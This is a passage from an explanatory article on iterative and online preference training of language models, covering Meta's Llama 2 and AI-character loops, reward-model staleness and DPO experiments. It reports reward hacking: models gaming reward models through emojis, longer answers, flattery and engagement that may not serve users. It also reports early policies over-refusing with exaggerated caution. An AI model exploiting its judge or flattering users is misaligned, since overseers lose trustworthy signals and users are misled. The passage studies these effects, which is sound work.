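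Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons so far but used mainly the latest batches for DPO, because it wanted the DPO pairs to resemble what the current policy would write. Old pairs are less useful because they mostly change the probability of answers the policy no longer gives. Tang and colleagues found something similar when they shuffled the data from an online run.

Old comparisons are more useful for training a reward model. Suppose raters in the first round reject answers full of exclamation marks, and the next policy stops writing them. Later comparisons will then contain hardly any exclamation marks, so a reward model trained only on those comparisons might reward exclamation marks, and the policy could start using them again.

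Meta left near-equal pairs out of both kinds of training. This removes noisy labels but becomes more expensive as answers grow more alike. If the share of near-equal pairs rises from 30% to 60%, the usable share falls from 70% to 40%, and each usable comparison costs 1.75 times as much.

Meta also added a term to the DPO loss that rewards the policy for making the preferred answer more likely. This counteracts the problem in the last row of the red leaves example, where both answers became less likely. Meta had also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less computing power and performed better, especially at following instructions.

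Using DPO also made training much less adaptive towards the reward model than PPO would have. The reward model mainly selected the best of 10 to 30 answers for the next stage of imitation, and DPO then trained on a fixed set of pairs. Training had about six rounds of feedback from people and, for the most part, only about six from the reward model.

### How quickly a reward model goes out of date

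*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent loop at Meta for the AI characters people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, the last eight after the public launch in July 2024. All started from Llama models and aimed to increase engagement, which Meta measured as breadth (how regularly people used the characters) and depth (how much they used them when they did).

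Raters compared responses by how engaging they were, and a reward model learned from their choices. Meta then trained each new policy to imitate selected responses, followed by some DPO and online reinforcement learning. After the launch, Meta tested new versions on real users for a week, typically sending 10% of traffic to the new version and 10% to the old one.

Nie and colleagues also measured how well each reward model predicted the next batch of human comparisons, and how much accuracy improved after they added that batch to the training data. In some comparisons, raters read a recorded conversation and judged the final responses, and in others they chatted with the character themselves.

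| New batch | Recorded chats, before training on it | Recorded chats, after | Live chats, before training on it | Live chats, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 57.2% | 72.1% | 50.3% | 64.4% |
| November 2024 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 51.0% | 62.8% |
| December 2024 | 61.9% | 74.2% | 54.6% | 66.9% |

On new live chats, the old reward models predicted raters' preferences barely better than chance. This supports Meta's earlier concern that reward models go out of date quickly. If a policy trains for a month against a reward model that can't predict what raters will prefer at the end of the month, much of that training may push the policy in the wrong direction.

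But other things may have changed along with the policy. Meta added image generation after the launch, and comparisons within one batch may have shared features that the next batch lacked. Training on new batches also did little to improve accuracy on old ones, though it didn't reduce it. Nie and colleagues conclude that each batch contains fairly distinct preferences. Part of the improvement after retraining could therefore come from learning the peculiarities of a batch, which would help the next policy less.

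Low accuracies are hard to interpret because noisy labels can hide what a reward model has learned. In another experiment, three raters judged each pair. A baseline not trained on these labels predicted one randomly chosen rater's label 59% of the time, and the trained reward models did so 59 to 60% of the time. On pairs where all three raters agreed, training raised accuracy from 67% to about 71%.

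The loop also made the prompts adaptive. In one test, Meta trained two policies from the same starting point, one on recent conversations with the latest version and the other on conversations with earlier versions. The first increased depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6% relative to the second. This suggests that adapting the prompts as well as the answers makes the search stronger.

### Reward, engagement and quality

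The twelfth version of Meta's characters is a clear case of overoptimisation in a live product. On conversations from users, the reward model scored it above the previous version 70.7% of the time, compared with 50 to 65% for successful versions. On Meta's internal conversations, it did so only 43.7% of the time. When Meta tested the twelfth version on users, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%.

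Emojis had become much more common in the eleventh and twelfth versions. The eleventh was one of the most successful, with depth up by 18.2%, so the emojis may have seemed harmless or even helpful at first. Meta then changed the instructions for raters and the mix of training data, and emoji use fell. It also decided to treat a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning sign and to aim for about 60%, which limits how hard each round can optimize against the reward model.

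These tests use engagement as the measure of success, so they can detect a policy that exploits the reward model and bores its users but miss one that keeps people talking in ways that are bad for them. Seven of the eight versions after the launch increased engagement. Even after the correction, the share of responses with emojis was more than three times the first version's, and the share with positive sentiment had risen from about 45% to 60%. Users may simply enjoy cheerful characters, or constant cheerfulness may make a conversation harder to leave. In the second case, the higher engagement would partly be unearned approval.

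Other measures were mixed. Refusals of harmless requests fell from over 20% to under 5%, and the characters followed their instructions more closely. But the seventh version solved 50.5% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it was based on. Weaker mathematics matters little for a social character, though it shows how a training loop can improve what its judge notices while something else gets worse.

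### How many rounds people can supply

A weekly loop allows at most 52 rounds a year. Meta's characters went through 15 versions in about 16 months, or roughly 11 a year. Each release took a week to test, so even instant labelling and training could not have made the loop faster than weekly.

Human raters could supply the number of judgements needed. Lanchantin and colleagues' chat runs used 1,500 updates with 32 pairs each, or 48,000 judgements, and Meta collected 49,375 in the fifth of its batches for Llama 2. If 32 raters were always available and each took five minutes per comparison, judging at every update would take 125 hours, or a little over five days. Five minutes per update is no longer than an iteration of PPO took on the largest Llama 2 model. But a company would need raters on call day and night, and nobody could check their labels before the policy trained on them.

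Large batches need more raters but are easier to organise. If each rater completes 100 comparisons a day, Meta's largest weekly batch needs about 500 people for five days. The raters can work at different times, and a second person can check a sample of their verdicts.

In exchange, the policy moves further between rounds. To test how far it could go, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one reward model and scored them with both. The scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores. Meta's PPO runs for Llama 2 were of similar length, though the models differ too much for a close comparison.

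This test can miss important errors because both halves came from the same raters. If those raters all liked invented links, both reward models would learn to reward them, and the models' scores would still agree. The KL penalty wouldn't have stopped the policy from moving, because Anthropic's penalty was so small that a KL divergence of 100 reduced the reward by only 0.1 points.

As in the theory of batched search, a few large rounds can be enough for a strong search if the judge stays the same and the policy moves far between rounds. A loop with six or 14 rounds and over a million judgements may therefore find much of what its raters wrongly reward.

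### Correcting the judge between batches

The interval between batches also gives developers time to change the judge. The reduction in emojis is one example. Meta also found that its characters often answered in English when users wrote in Hindi, partly because the reward model preferred English responses. Meta collected extra comparisons to correct this preference and added suitable examples to the other training data. These failures then fell from 75% to 1.5%. For Llama 3, Meta reviewed the comparisons after collecting them and gave the raters feedback.

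Regular reviews can catch a growing habit early. Suppose 0.1% of answers cite an invented study at first, and each round triples the odds. If reviewers read 200 random answers from every version, they should see the following:

| Version | Share of answers with an invented study | Expected number among 200 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| After 1 round | 0.3% | 0.6 |
| After 2 rounds | 0.9% | 1.8 |
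| After 3 rounds | 2.6% | 5 |
| After 4 rounds | 7.5% | 15 |
| After 5 rounds | 20% | 39 |

Developers would probably notice the problem after two or three rounds if they checked the citations. They can also inspect or pause an online run, but a batched loop stops after each round anyway, and people have to decide what happens next.

Developers can also refuse to continue from a bad version. In the loops for Llama 2 and the AI characters, each new policy started from a base model instead of the previous version's weights. The previous version could still affect the new one's behavior through the training data. When Meta trained the third version of Llama 2 only on the best answers from the second, the new version became worse at some tasks, such as writing poems that rhyme. Meta then included the best answers from all earlier versions and says this solved the problem, though it gives no figures.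 Since a bad version's answers can pass on its flaws, a developer who drops that version should also consider dropping the answers it wrote.

Changing the raters' instructions may make old labels contradict new ones. If raters used to reward emojis and now reject them, a reward model trained on all the comparisons learns a mixture of both rules. Nie and colleagues kept their guidelines as constant as they could for this reason, and they believe this consistency is why new batches didn't reduce accuracy on old ones. A developer may therefore have to choose between correcting a judge quickly and continuing to use years of earlier judgements.

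Some errors come from the question raters are asked, and more rounds with the same question won't remove them. To explore how the model could fail, Anthropic asked raters to choose the more harmful response when it collected data on harmful requests. The reward model learned what to avoid but saw few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. Some early policies responded to almost any sensitive message with exaggerated caution, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed mild displeasure. Anthropic partly fixed this by training on more prompts about helpfulness, and planned to ask future raters for the best response instead.

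## Iterative and semi-online DPO: changing the number of rounds

When a reward model does the judging, researchers can measure the effect of extra rounds by keeping the judge and the number of judgements the same and changing how often the policy writes new answers. Experiments with human raters can't isolate this effect because too much else changes from one batch to the next. Most of these reward-model experiments use DPO, because its loss accepts preference pairs from any source and the same training code works for one round or a thousand.

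### The loop

Iterative DPO starts from a policy $\pi_0$, usually a model that already follows instructions. Round $t$ then has four steps:

1. The latest policy, $\pi_{t-1}$, writes two or more answers to each prompt in a set.
2. The judge scores or compares them, and developers keep one preferred and one rejected answer per prompt, often the best and the worst.
3. The policy trains on these pairs with the DPO loss and becomes $\pi_t$.
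4. Developers either keep $\pi_0$ as the reference policy for the next round or replace it with $\pi_t$.

They repeat this until the policy stops improving or the budget runs out. Semi-online DPO is the same loop with much less training in step 3, sometimes only five updates.

The prompts can change between rounds or stay the same. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) describes both. With a very large set of mathematics problems, each round used about 160,000 new ones. With a smaller set, every round reused all the problems, and training continued until there were no further gains. For programming, each round mixed new problems with old ones.

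Replacing the reference in step 4 directly changes the gradient. In the example about red leaves, training reduced the pair's weight from 0.50 to 0.31. The margin measures change relative to the reference, so making the trained policy the new reference returns the margin to zero and the weight to 0.50. The same pair then pushes the policy about 60% harder than it would have with the old reference. With a fixed reference, this push weakens as the policy learns the preference, but replacing the reference every round restores it each time, even if the preference is mistaken.

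The starting weights for step 3 also vary. Research on iterative DPO usually continues from $\pi_{t-1}$, whereas Meta trained each new version of Llama 2 from a base model.

### One extra round

Xu and colleagues trained a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters on about 9,600 preference pairs and varied how many rounds they collected the pairs over. They tried 1, 2, 6, 15 and 600 rounds on summaries of Reddit posts, and 1, 2, 3 and 150 on requests for help. At the start of every round, they set the reference model to the latest policy. For comparison, they also ran DPO with new pairs at every step and a fixed reference. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the policy's answer beats one written by a person.

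| Training | Reference | Summaries | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | – | 38.8% | 66.2% |
| One round (offline DPO) | fixed | 72.0% | 82.2% |
| Two rounds | moves once | 80.2% | 89.1% |
| A round at every step | fixed | 77.2% | 90.6% |
| A round at every step | moves at every step | 89.5% | 93.5% |

One extra round raised the win rate by 8.2 points on summaries and 6.9 on helpfulness, with no extra judgements. Each figure averages three runs, whose standard deviation was 1 to 4 points for one and two rounds, so the gains are probably real but their size is uncertain. Xu and colleagues plot the results for 3, 6 and 15 rounds and conclude that collecting pairs more often works better.

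On summaries, the search was still getting stronger after two rounds. The second round raised the policy's odds of beating the human summaries from 2.6:1 to about 4:1, and the remaining 598 rounds raised them to 8.5:1. Those 598 rounds added 9.3 percentage points, little more than the second round alone, but late gains look small when percentages are close to 100.

Some of these gains come from the moving reference, whose effect can be separated from that of new pairs when every step is a new round. On summaries, new pairs alone added 5.2 points to offline DPO, and moving the reference added another 12.3. On helpfulness, new pairs contributed more, adding 8.4 points compared with 2.9 from the moving reference. The split also depends on the loss. With IPO in place of DPO, new pairs added 15.2 points on summaries and the moving reference added 4.9.

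The two-round runs don't allow this comparison, because the reference moved in all of them. On summaries, two rounds with a moving reference beat 600 rounds with a fixed one by 3 points. Unless two rounds of new pairs are better than 600, the moving reference must explain at least part of the second round's gain. On helpfulness, new pairs could explain the whole gain.

Xu and colleagues think a moving reference helps because it keeps the policy close to the model that wrote the latest answers. A fixed reference that had already gone through their full training did worse than the moving one, so having a better model as the reference isn't enough. But moving the reference also weakens the KL penalty, as described earlier, and a policy that moves further can score higher with the same judge. This less welcome explanation fits their results equally well.

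We can't tell from either explanation whether the answers improved. The same reward model was used to label the training pairs and to compute the win rates, so the table shows only how the answers score under that model. In terms of attack strength, $A$ rose by 8.2 points for the same number of judgements, and nobody measured $Q$. By the reward model's scores, a small model wrote better summaries than people nine times out of ten. That may be partly true, since people often summarise their own Reddit posts carelessly, but it may also be partly due to a bias specific to this reward model.

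Moving the reference at every step also made training unstable. Xu and colleagues trained small sets of added weights instead of the whole model. With a single set, the policy deteriorated early. Training five sets and merging them solved the problem, but using a slowly moving average of the policy's weights as the reference did not.

### From one round to 1,500

Lanchantin and colleagues used a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and judges that were not used in training. They varied the interval $s$ from infinity to one update.

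For mathematics, a program compared each final answer with the known solution, and DPO trained on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. For chat, a reward model with 8 billion parameters ranked the answers to 1,000 real user prompts. GPT-4o then judged the finished chat policies on AlpacaEval, with a correction for length, and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 demanding user requests.

| Interval | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
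|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 47.4% | 33.9% | 32.0% | 27.8% |
| $s = \infty$ (offline) | 53.7% | 36.4% | 39.4% | 38.2% |
| $s = 100$ | 58.9% | 39.3% | unstable | unstable |
| $s = 10$ | 57.2% | 39.4% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| $s = 5$ | – | – | 58.5% | 49.8% |
| $s = 1$ (online) | 58.7% | 39.6% | 62.8% | 50.4% |

On mathematics, refreshing the answers every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing them at every update. On AlpacaEval, refreshing them every 10 updates closed 93% of the gap between offline and online training. Online training with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt, scored 58.1% on Math500 and 59.1% on AlpacaEval, about the same as online DPO.

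Arena-Hard is an exception. With GPT-4o as the judge, an interval of 10 closed only 39% of the gap, and the difference from online training was well outside the margin of error. With an earlier version of GPT-4 as the judge, the scores were nearly tied at 59.4% and 60.1%. Going from an interval of 10 to 5 also lowered the AlpacaEval score and raised the Arena-Hard score. The reported errors cover only the evaluation, so differences of a few points between intervals may come from chance differences between training runs.

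In the mathematics comparison, only the semi-online and online runs updated the reference model, so part of their advantage over offline training may come from those updates. The chat comparison avoids this problem, so its results are better evidence that new answers help, and they show a larger benefit.

The mathematics results are also weak evidence about exploiting a judge, because the judge is a program that checks answers against known solutions and makes few mistakes. The plateau in those results mostly shows how quickly the policy learns what it can from this method. The reward model used for chat has errors to exploit, so the plateau in the chat results is more direct evidence about attack strength.

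Chat training with an interval of 100 was too unstable to use. At this interval the policy sees each prompt about three times before the sampling policy changes, but this repetition can't fully explain the instability, because offline training never changes the sampling policy and still gave a usable model. The settings may also have contributed. The chat runs used a KL penalty a tenth as strong as in the mathematics runs, and a much smaller value of an optimiser constant that Lanchantin and colleagues found helpful for preventing collapses. Without this interval, their chat results include nothing between one round and 150.

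### How few rounds are enough

Lanchantin and colleagues kept the best checkpoint from each run, so the policy they evaluated at an interval of 10 may have needed fewer than 150 rounds. But even 50 rounds would be far more than the six human rounds for Llama 3 or the 14 batches for Llama 2. The chat experiment therefore didn't test anything like training on a few large batches of human labels, although "semi-online training is as good as online training" can sound as if it covers that case.

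The small difference between 150 and 1,500 rounds is also unsurprising, because ten updates at a low learning rate hardly change a policy. Slightly out-of-date answers did no harm in Tang and colleagues' experiments either. We can infer little from this result about a loop in which the policy trains for a week between rounds.

Other experiments tested numbers of rounds between one and 150. Xu and colleagues tried 2, 6 and 15 rounds, but measured the results only with their reward model. *AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a paper mostly by ByteDance researchers, held the total number of pairs constant and divided it into different numbers of rounds. The policy was Mistral-7B-Instruct, the judge was a small ranking model called PairRM, and GPT-4-Turbo did the evaluation. More rounds with fewer pairs in each gave better peak performance and more stable training, up to a point where smaller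 rounds brought only marginal gains. The researchers settled on 20,000 pairs per round in batches of 256, which means a new round about every 78 updates. That is close to the interval that failed on chat for Lanchantin and colleagues, so the right interval depends on the settings.

*Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) compared three rounds of training on new answers with repeated passes over the first round's pairs. The extra passes brought no significant improvement after the first, while the new rounds did. The judge's average score for the policy's answers rose from −6.57 in the first round to −5.28 in the second and −4.31 in the third. The new rounds also used more judgements, so the comparison shows the combined effect of new labels and adaptivity.

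These results suggest that the early rounds provide much of the strength of an online search, as the theory of batched search predicts. The share depends on the task. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the second round gave a little under half of the total improvement over offline DPO on summaries and about 60% on helpfulness, though the moving reference contributed to the total in both cases. The evidence for a plateau is good at around 150 rounds but thin at 6 or 14, where loops with human feedback fall.

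Nobody seems to have directly repeated the sweep by Lanchantin and colleagues, but several later projects have relied on it. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Property-Driven Protein Inverse Folding with Multi-Objective Preference Alignment*, chose semi-online DPO for designing proteins because it let them run their models of protein properties in batches between stretches of training. *CoRe* (2026) describes a model that rewrites search queries for a video service and receives new training every week. The project builds one set of pairs per phase to save time, and reports that its experience is consistent with semi-online training closing most of the gap between offline and online training. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) proposes going further, with only a few refreshes and thousands of updates between them.

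Attack strength may keep rising with more rounds even after win rate levels off. Comparing attack strength across intervals would require the training judge's approval and an independent measure of quality for every value of $s$. The AlpacaEval scores come from a different judge, GPT-4o, which is an improvement on the experiments of Xu and colleagues, but GPT-4o may share some preferences with the reward model. If 150 rounds produce the same unearned approval as 1,500, refreshing the answers less often within that range saves computing time but doesn't make the search safer.

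### Longer answers and less variety

In these experiments, policies exploit their judges most visibly by writing longer answers. In the chat runs of Lanchantin and colleagues, answers generally grew longer over time in both semi-online and online training, because the reward model favoured length. The researchers left the reward model uncorrected and chose checkpoints by a reward that takes length into account. This keeps the worst cases out of the results but doesn't change the pressure on the policy during training.

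Shen and colleagues measured a similar effect in a single round. They trained Mistral-7B once on answers from UltraFeedback and once on its own answers, with PairRM as the judge both times.

| Source of the answers | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 16.4% | 20.8% | 1,623 |
| The policy itself | 25.2% | 23.7% | 2,198 |

Training the model on its own answers raised the win rate by 8.8 points, but only by 2.9 after correcting for length. If the correction is about right, two-thirds of the gain came from longer answers. Further rounds improved performance but made the length problem worse. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, win rate and length also rose quickly from round to round unless the loss penalized length.

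Shen and colleagues suspect that the cause is the similarity of the policy's answers. When the policy wrote both the preferred and rejected answers, their similarity was 0.86, compared with 0.64 for UltraFeedback (identical texts score 1). The judge has trouble ranking such similar answers, but DPO still forces the policy to separate them. As described earlier for human raters, a small bias decides more comparisons when the answers are close in quality. When a policy writes its own pairs, this happens from the first round.

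Their remedy changes the DPO loss to

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(s_\theta - (1+\alpha)\,s_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

Here $s_\theta$ is the policy's log-probability for the preferred answer minus that for the rejected one, and $s_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same difference for the reference. With $\alpha = 0$ this is ordinary DPO. At the start of a round the policy equals the reference, so DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.50, while the new loss gives each pair a weight of $\sigma(\alpha\beta s_{\mathrm{ref}})$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, a pair whose preferred answer was already more likely, with $s_{\mathrm{ref}} = 20$, gets a weight of 0.73, and one with $s_{\mathrm{ref}} = -20$ gets 0.27.

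Long answers usually have lower probabilities, because each additional word lowers the probability of the whole answer. The new loss therefore tends to give more weight to pairs where the judge preferred the shorter answer. Combined with a term that keeps preferred answers likely, it reached similar or better scores than some other losses, with much shorter answers. However, it gives the most weight to pairs where the reference also assigns the judge's preferred answer a higher probability. If the reference already writes flattering answers and the judge prefers them, the loss will make the model learn to flatter faster.

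Answers can also get shorter. In the mathematics runs of Lanchantin and colleagues, the starting model's shorter answers were more often correct. Online DPO with a fixed reference sometimes became unstable, answers became extremely short, and accuracy fell. Training can therefore instill a bad habit even when the judge makes almost no mistakes, if the habit correlates with correct answers at the start. Moving the reference prevented this collapse, but in Xu and colleagues' experiments it made training unstable, so neither choice is safe in general.

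Training also reduced variety. Lanchantin and colleagues measured the entropy of the policy's next-word predictions, which is high when many continuations are plausible and close to zero when the policy is nearly certain. In mathematics, entropy fell substantially in the semi-online and online runs. They saw no such fall in the offline runs, but they measured entropy there on answers from the starting policy, so they could have missed one. Chat training reduced entropy less. Adding an entropy reward to the loss didn't reliably keep entropy stable.

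Low entropy makes later rounds less adaptive. If the policy writes almost the same answer every time, the judge receives nearly identical pairs and the search has little new to test. Part of the plateau may therefore come from this loss of variety, and a method that preserved variety might keep finding more good answers and more errors in the judge.

Other abilities can decline while approval rises. After online training on chat prompts, the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 62.8% on AlpacaEval, well above the 43.5% of the 70-billion-parameter model from the same family, but its accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. The smaller model had probably not become the better assistant overall, and it still trailed the larger one on Arena-Hard. Training on chat and mathematics prompts together mostly avoided the damage, and the resulting model scored 65.6% on AlpacaEval and 57.3% on Math500.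 In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, the average score on six standard benchmarks fell from 69.9 after the first round to 68.7 after the third, and one of the six dropped by almost 8 points.

Too many rounds can also hurt performance on the task itself. *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (2024) trained agents to shop on a simulated website, query databases and do household chores in a text-based world, using a form of DPO that also compares single steps within a task.

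| Rounds | Shopping | Databases | Household chores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.6 | 56.6 | 68.7 |
| 2 | 63.7 | 58.2 | 70.2 |
| 3 | 68.2 | 59.2 | 74.7 |
| 4 | 71.3 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| 5 | 68.1 | 57.9 | 71.4 |

Scores peaked after three or four rounds and then declined, which the paper attributes to overfitting the training tasks. After the fifth round, every score was still higher than after the first. A developer who had run only three rounds would have seen only steady improvement.

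### Moving the reference or starting again

*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) supports Xu and colleagues' finding that a moving reference improves scores. It reports that replacing the reference after every round beat a fixed one by a large margin on mathematics problems, though the variety of the agent's solutions fell quickly. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) argues that this practice can let errors accumulate. If noisy preferences push the policy in a wrong direction during one round, the resulting policy becomes the reference for the next, so training no longer discourages the error as a departure from the reference, as it would if the reference were fixed.

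A moving reference can help even without new labels from the judge. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a fixed set of answers from other models, labelled once by a reward model. It set the reference at every step to the policy from one step earlier, and limited how much the probability of any single word could change relative to the reference. In the same experiments, ordinary online methods had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of their offline versions. Offline DPO matched online DPO only with both changes, though most of the improvement came from the moving reference.

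This complicates the case for extra rounds, because if a policy can reach the same win rate with a single round of labels, part of the apparent benefit of consulting the judge again comes from how the policy trains on the answers. Liu and colleagues explain their result by the way people perceive probabilities, but the result doesn't depend on that theory. The policy did clearly worse when they trained it on the quarter of the answers to which the starting model assigned the lowest probability, and they don't expect the method to work with every offline dataset.

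They also tested less frequent sampling on mathematics problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. GRPO did significantly worse when it collected new answers every 64 steps, with 64 times as many each time, than when it collected them at every step. Their two changes removed the difference, and both schedules solved about 59% of the test problems. This time, updating the reference at every step made training collapse, while updating it every 12 to 24 steps worked. Old answers therefore seem to harm plain GRPO more than they harmed the DPO runs of Lanchantin and colleagues, where an interval of 100 did no harm on mathematics. The models and settings also differ, so the loss function may not be the only reason.

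The choice of starting weights may matter even more for bad habits. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct a mild trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone, and then ran several rounds of DPO. In every round the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model. This imitates users who always favour the newer version. GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly each model showed the trait.

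When each round continued from the previous round's weights, the trait usually grew, sometimes to an extreme. When each round restarted from the original model, the trait mostly stayed level or faded. The exception was training with a large dataset and a constant learning rate, where the trait grew until the second round and then stopped. This is probably because a model restarted from the original weights has to relearn the whole trait and at best catches up with the model it learns from, while the same comparison strengthens the trait further in a model that already has it.

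Roe and colleagues moved the reference together with the starting weights, so their experiment can't show which of the two caused the growth. They also had no real judge. The newer model always won, whereas a person might stop preferring superstitious answers once they became absurd. Their results still show that the number of rounds alone doesn't determine the strength of a search. Both versions of the loop ran for the same number of rounds and sampled from the latest model, but only one reliably amplified the trait.

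Growth also produced signs that a developer could look for. In one representative run, the average sentence became much shorter by the fourth round, but GPT-4o-mini's coherence score fell only a little, so a developer who watched only that score could have missed the change.

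## Online training with an AI judge

In online AI feedback (Guo et al., 2024), a general language model replaces both the raters and the reward model. It follows written instructions about what makes an answer good, so it doesn't need to be trained on preference data first, and it is practical to query at every update.

### One update, step by step

Each update has four steps:

1. The current policy writes two answers to each of 128 prompts.
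2. For each pair, the judge reads the prompt, both answers and its instructions, and replies "1" or "2". The researchers record how probable the judge makes each reply.
3. The judge compares the same two answers in reverse order, and the researchers average the results.
4. The answer with the higher average becomes the preferred one, and the policy takes one training step on the 128 pairs.

Suppose the judge gives an answer a 70% chance of being better when it comes first and a 40% chance when it comes second. The average is 55%, so the answer wins, although it would have lost a single comparison in which it came second.

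Step 4 can use DPO, IPO or SLiC, a third loss for preference pairs. SLiC's loss is $\max(0, 1-m)$, where $m$ is the margin, so it pushes the two answers apart until the margin reaches 1, after which the pair no longer affects training. Guo and colleagues set SLiC's $\beta$ to 0.002. At that setting, the margin reaches 1 only if training widens the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities by 500, so in practice the push probably never stopped.

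The update treats the answers and the judge's verdict as fixed, so it doesn't calculate how a change in the policy would alter the next verdict. As in a black-box attack, training uses only the judge's verdicts.

### Results with PaLM 2

Guo and colleagues trained PaLM 2-XS, the smallest of the Google models they used, and used PaLM 2-L, the largest, as the judge. They trained the offline policies on existing datasets of human preferences. Human raters then compared the best online and offline DPO policies and scored their answers from 1 to 5.

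| Task | Online preferred | Tie | Offline preferred | Online score | Offline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| Helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| Harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 | 3.57 |

Online training also clearly beat offline training on summaries when the method was IPO or SLiC. In a four-way comparison of summaries, raters chose online DPO 58% of the time, offline DPO 7%, and two reinforcement-learning methods 6% and 3%. The rest were ties.

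Gemini Pro, another Google model, judged the summary policies during training. Offline DPO was ahead at first, but its win rate against the starting policy dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps. Online DPO kept improving and overtook it at around 4,000. This late decline can't explain the human results, because the researchers picked the best version of each policy for the raters.

### What the comparison can't separate

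The offline policy learned from people's verdicts on a fixed set of answers, while the online policy learned from PaLM 2-L's verdicts on answers the policy generated itself. The two therefore differed in the judge and the number of verdicts as well as the number of rounds. Online training used about 1.5 million verdicts (12,000 steps of 128 pairs). The gap of 63.7% to 7.7% could come from more adaptive training, a better or more consistent judge, or the extra verdicts.

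A comparison with *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF) removes part of the problem. In RLAIF, an AI judge labels a set of pairs once, a reward model learns from the labels, and the policy trains against the reward model. Guo and colleagues again used PaLM 2-L as the judge. They also ran online DPO with RLAIF's reward model as the judge instead of PaLM 2-L.

| Training | Source of the verdicts during training | Rounds with people | Rounds with PaLM 2-L |
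|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | people | 1 | none |
| RLHF | reward model trained on human labels | 1 | none |
| RLAIF | reward model trained on PaLM 2-L's labels | none | 1 |
| Online DPO with RLAIF's reward model | the same reward model | none | 1 |
| Online AI feedback | PaLM 2-L itself | none | one per update |

Online AI feedback easily beat RLAIF. Both methods used PaLM 2-L as the labeler, so the gap can't come from a difference between human and AI labels. The methods use different training algorithms, and RLAIF trains its policy with a reward model that imitates PaLM 2-L instead of with PaLM 2-L itself. The algorithm explains some of the gap, because online DPO with RLAIF's reward model did better than RLAIF.

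Gemini Pro judged that same run's answers better in less than 30% of comparisons with the run that used online AI feedback. Both runs used online DPO and had fresh answers judged at every update, so this comparison comes closest in the study to isolating adaptivity towards PaLM 2-L. Guo and colleagues suspect that the frozen reward model became less reliable as the policy's answers changed. The reward model may also have been a poor copy of PaLM 2-L from the start, and if its training set was an ordinary size, it learned from far fewer PaLM 2-L verdicts than the other run did. Training offline DPO on PaLM 2-L's labels for the fixed dataset would be a cleaner test, but Guo and colleagues don't report one.

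They did repeat online DPO on summaries with smaller judges. The table shows how often the resulting policy won, again according to Gemini Pro:

| Judge | Against the starting policy | Against offline DPO | Against RLAIF | Against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 82.3% | 35.8% | 41.3% | 50.4% |
| PaLM 2-S | 86.9% | 46.7% | 52.5% | 63.9% |
| PaLM 2-L | 95.2% | 82.1% | 82.4% | 87.5% |

All three runs used their judge at every update, but only the one with the largest judge beat offline DPO, so the judge's quality determined whether online training won on this task. Human raters saw a smaller difference, giving the policy trained with the smallest judge an average score of 3.41 and offline DPO 3.46. On helpfulness, where the trained model was the slightly larger PaLM 2-S, even the policy trained with the smallest judge beat offline DPO 59% of the time.

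He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, repeated the main comparison using other models. They trained Qwen2-7B with Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the judge, then used GPT-4-Turbo to compare the trained models with the starting policy. The figures are averages of three runs.

| Task | Offline DPO wins | Online DPO wins | Offline length in characters | Online length in characters |
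|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 67.2% | 78.5% | 160 | 207 |
| Helpfulness | 81.3% | 89.8% | 275 | 654 |
| Harmlessness | 77.9% | 83.6% | 115 | 45 |

Online DPO won again on all three tasks, so the result doesn't depend on Google's models. But the offline policy again learned from human labels, so the rerun has the same confound as the original. Online IPO scored slightly lower than offline DPO on helpfulness.

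He and colleagues also had the judge score single answers instead of choosing between two. The reinforcement-learning methods that used these scores needed three to five times fewer judgements than those that used only the choice. Attacks on image classifiers similarly need fewer queries when the replies contain more information.

### Correcting the judge in words

A developer can change what an AI judge rewards by editing its instructions. Guo and colleagues told PaLM 2-L to favour "helpful and short" answers, and then "helpful and very short" ones. The average length of the policy's answers fell from about 120 tokens (words or parts of words) to 90 with the first instruction and 40 with the second. Human raters' scores also fell, from 4.08 to 3.72 and 3.26 respectively, but stayed above the starting policy's 3.19. Scores may have fallen because the shorter answers were less useful or because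 the raters preferred long ones.

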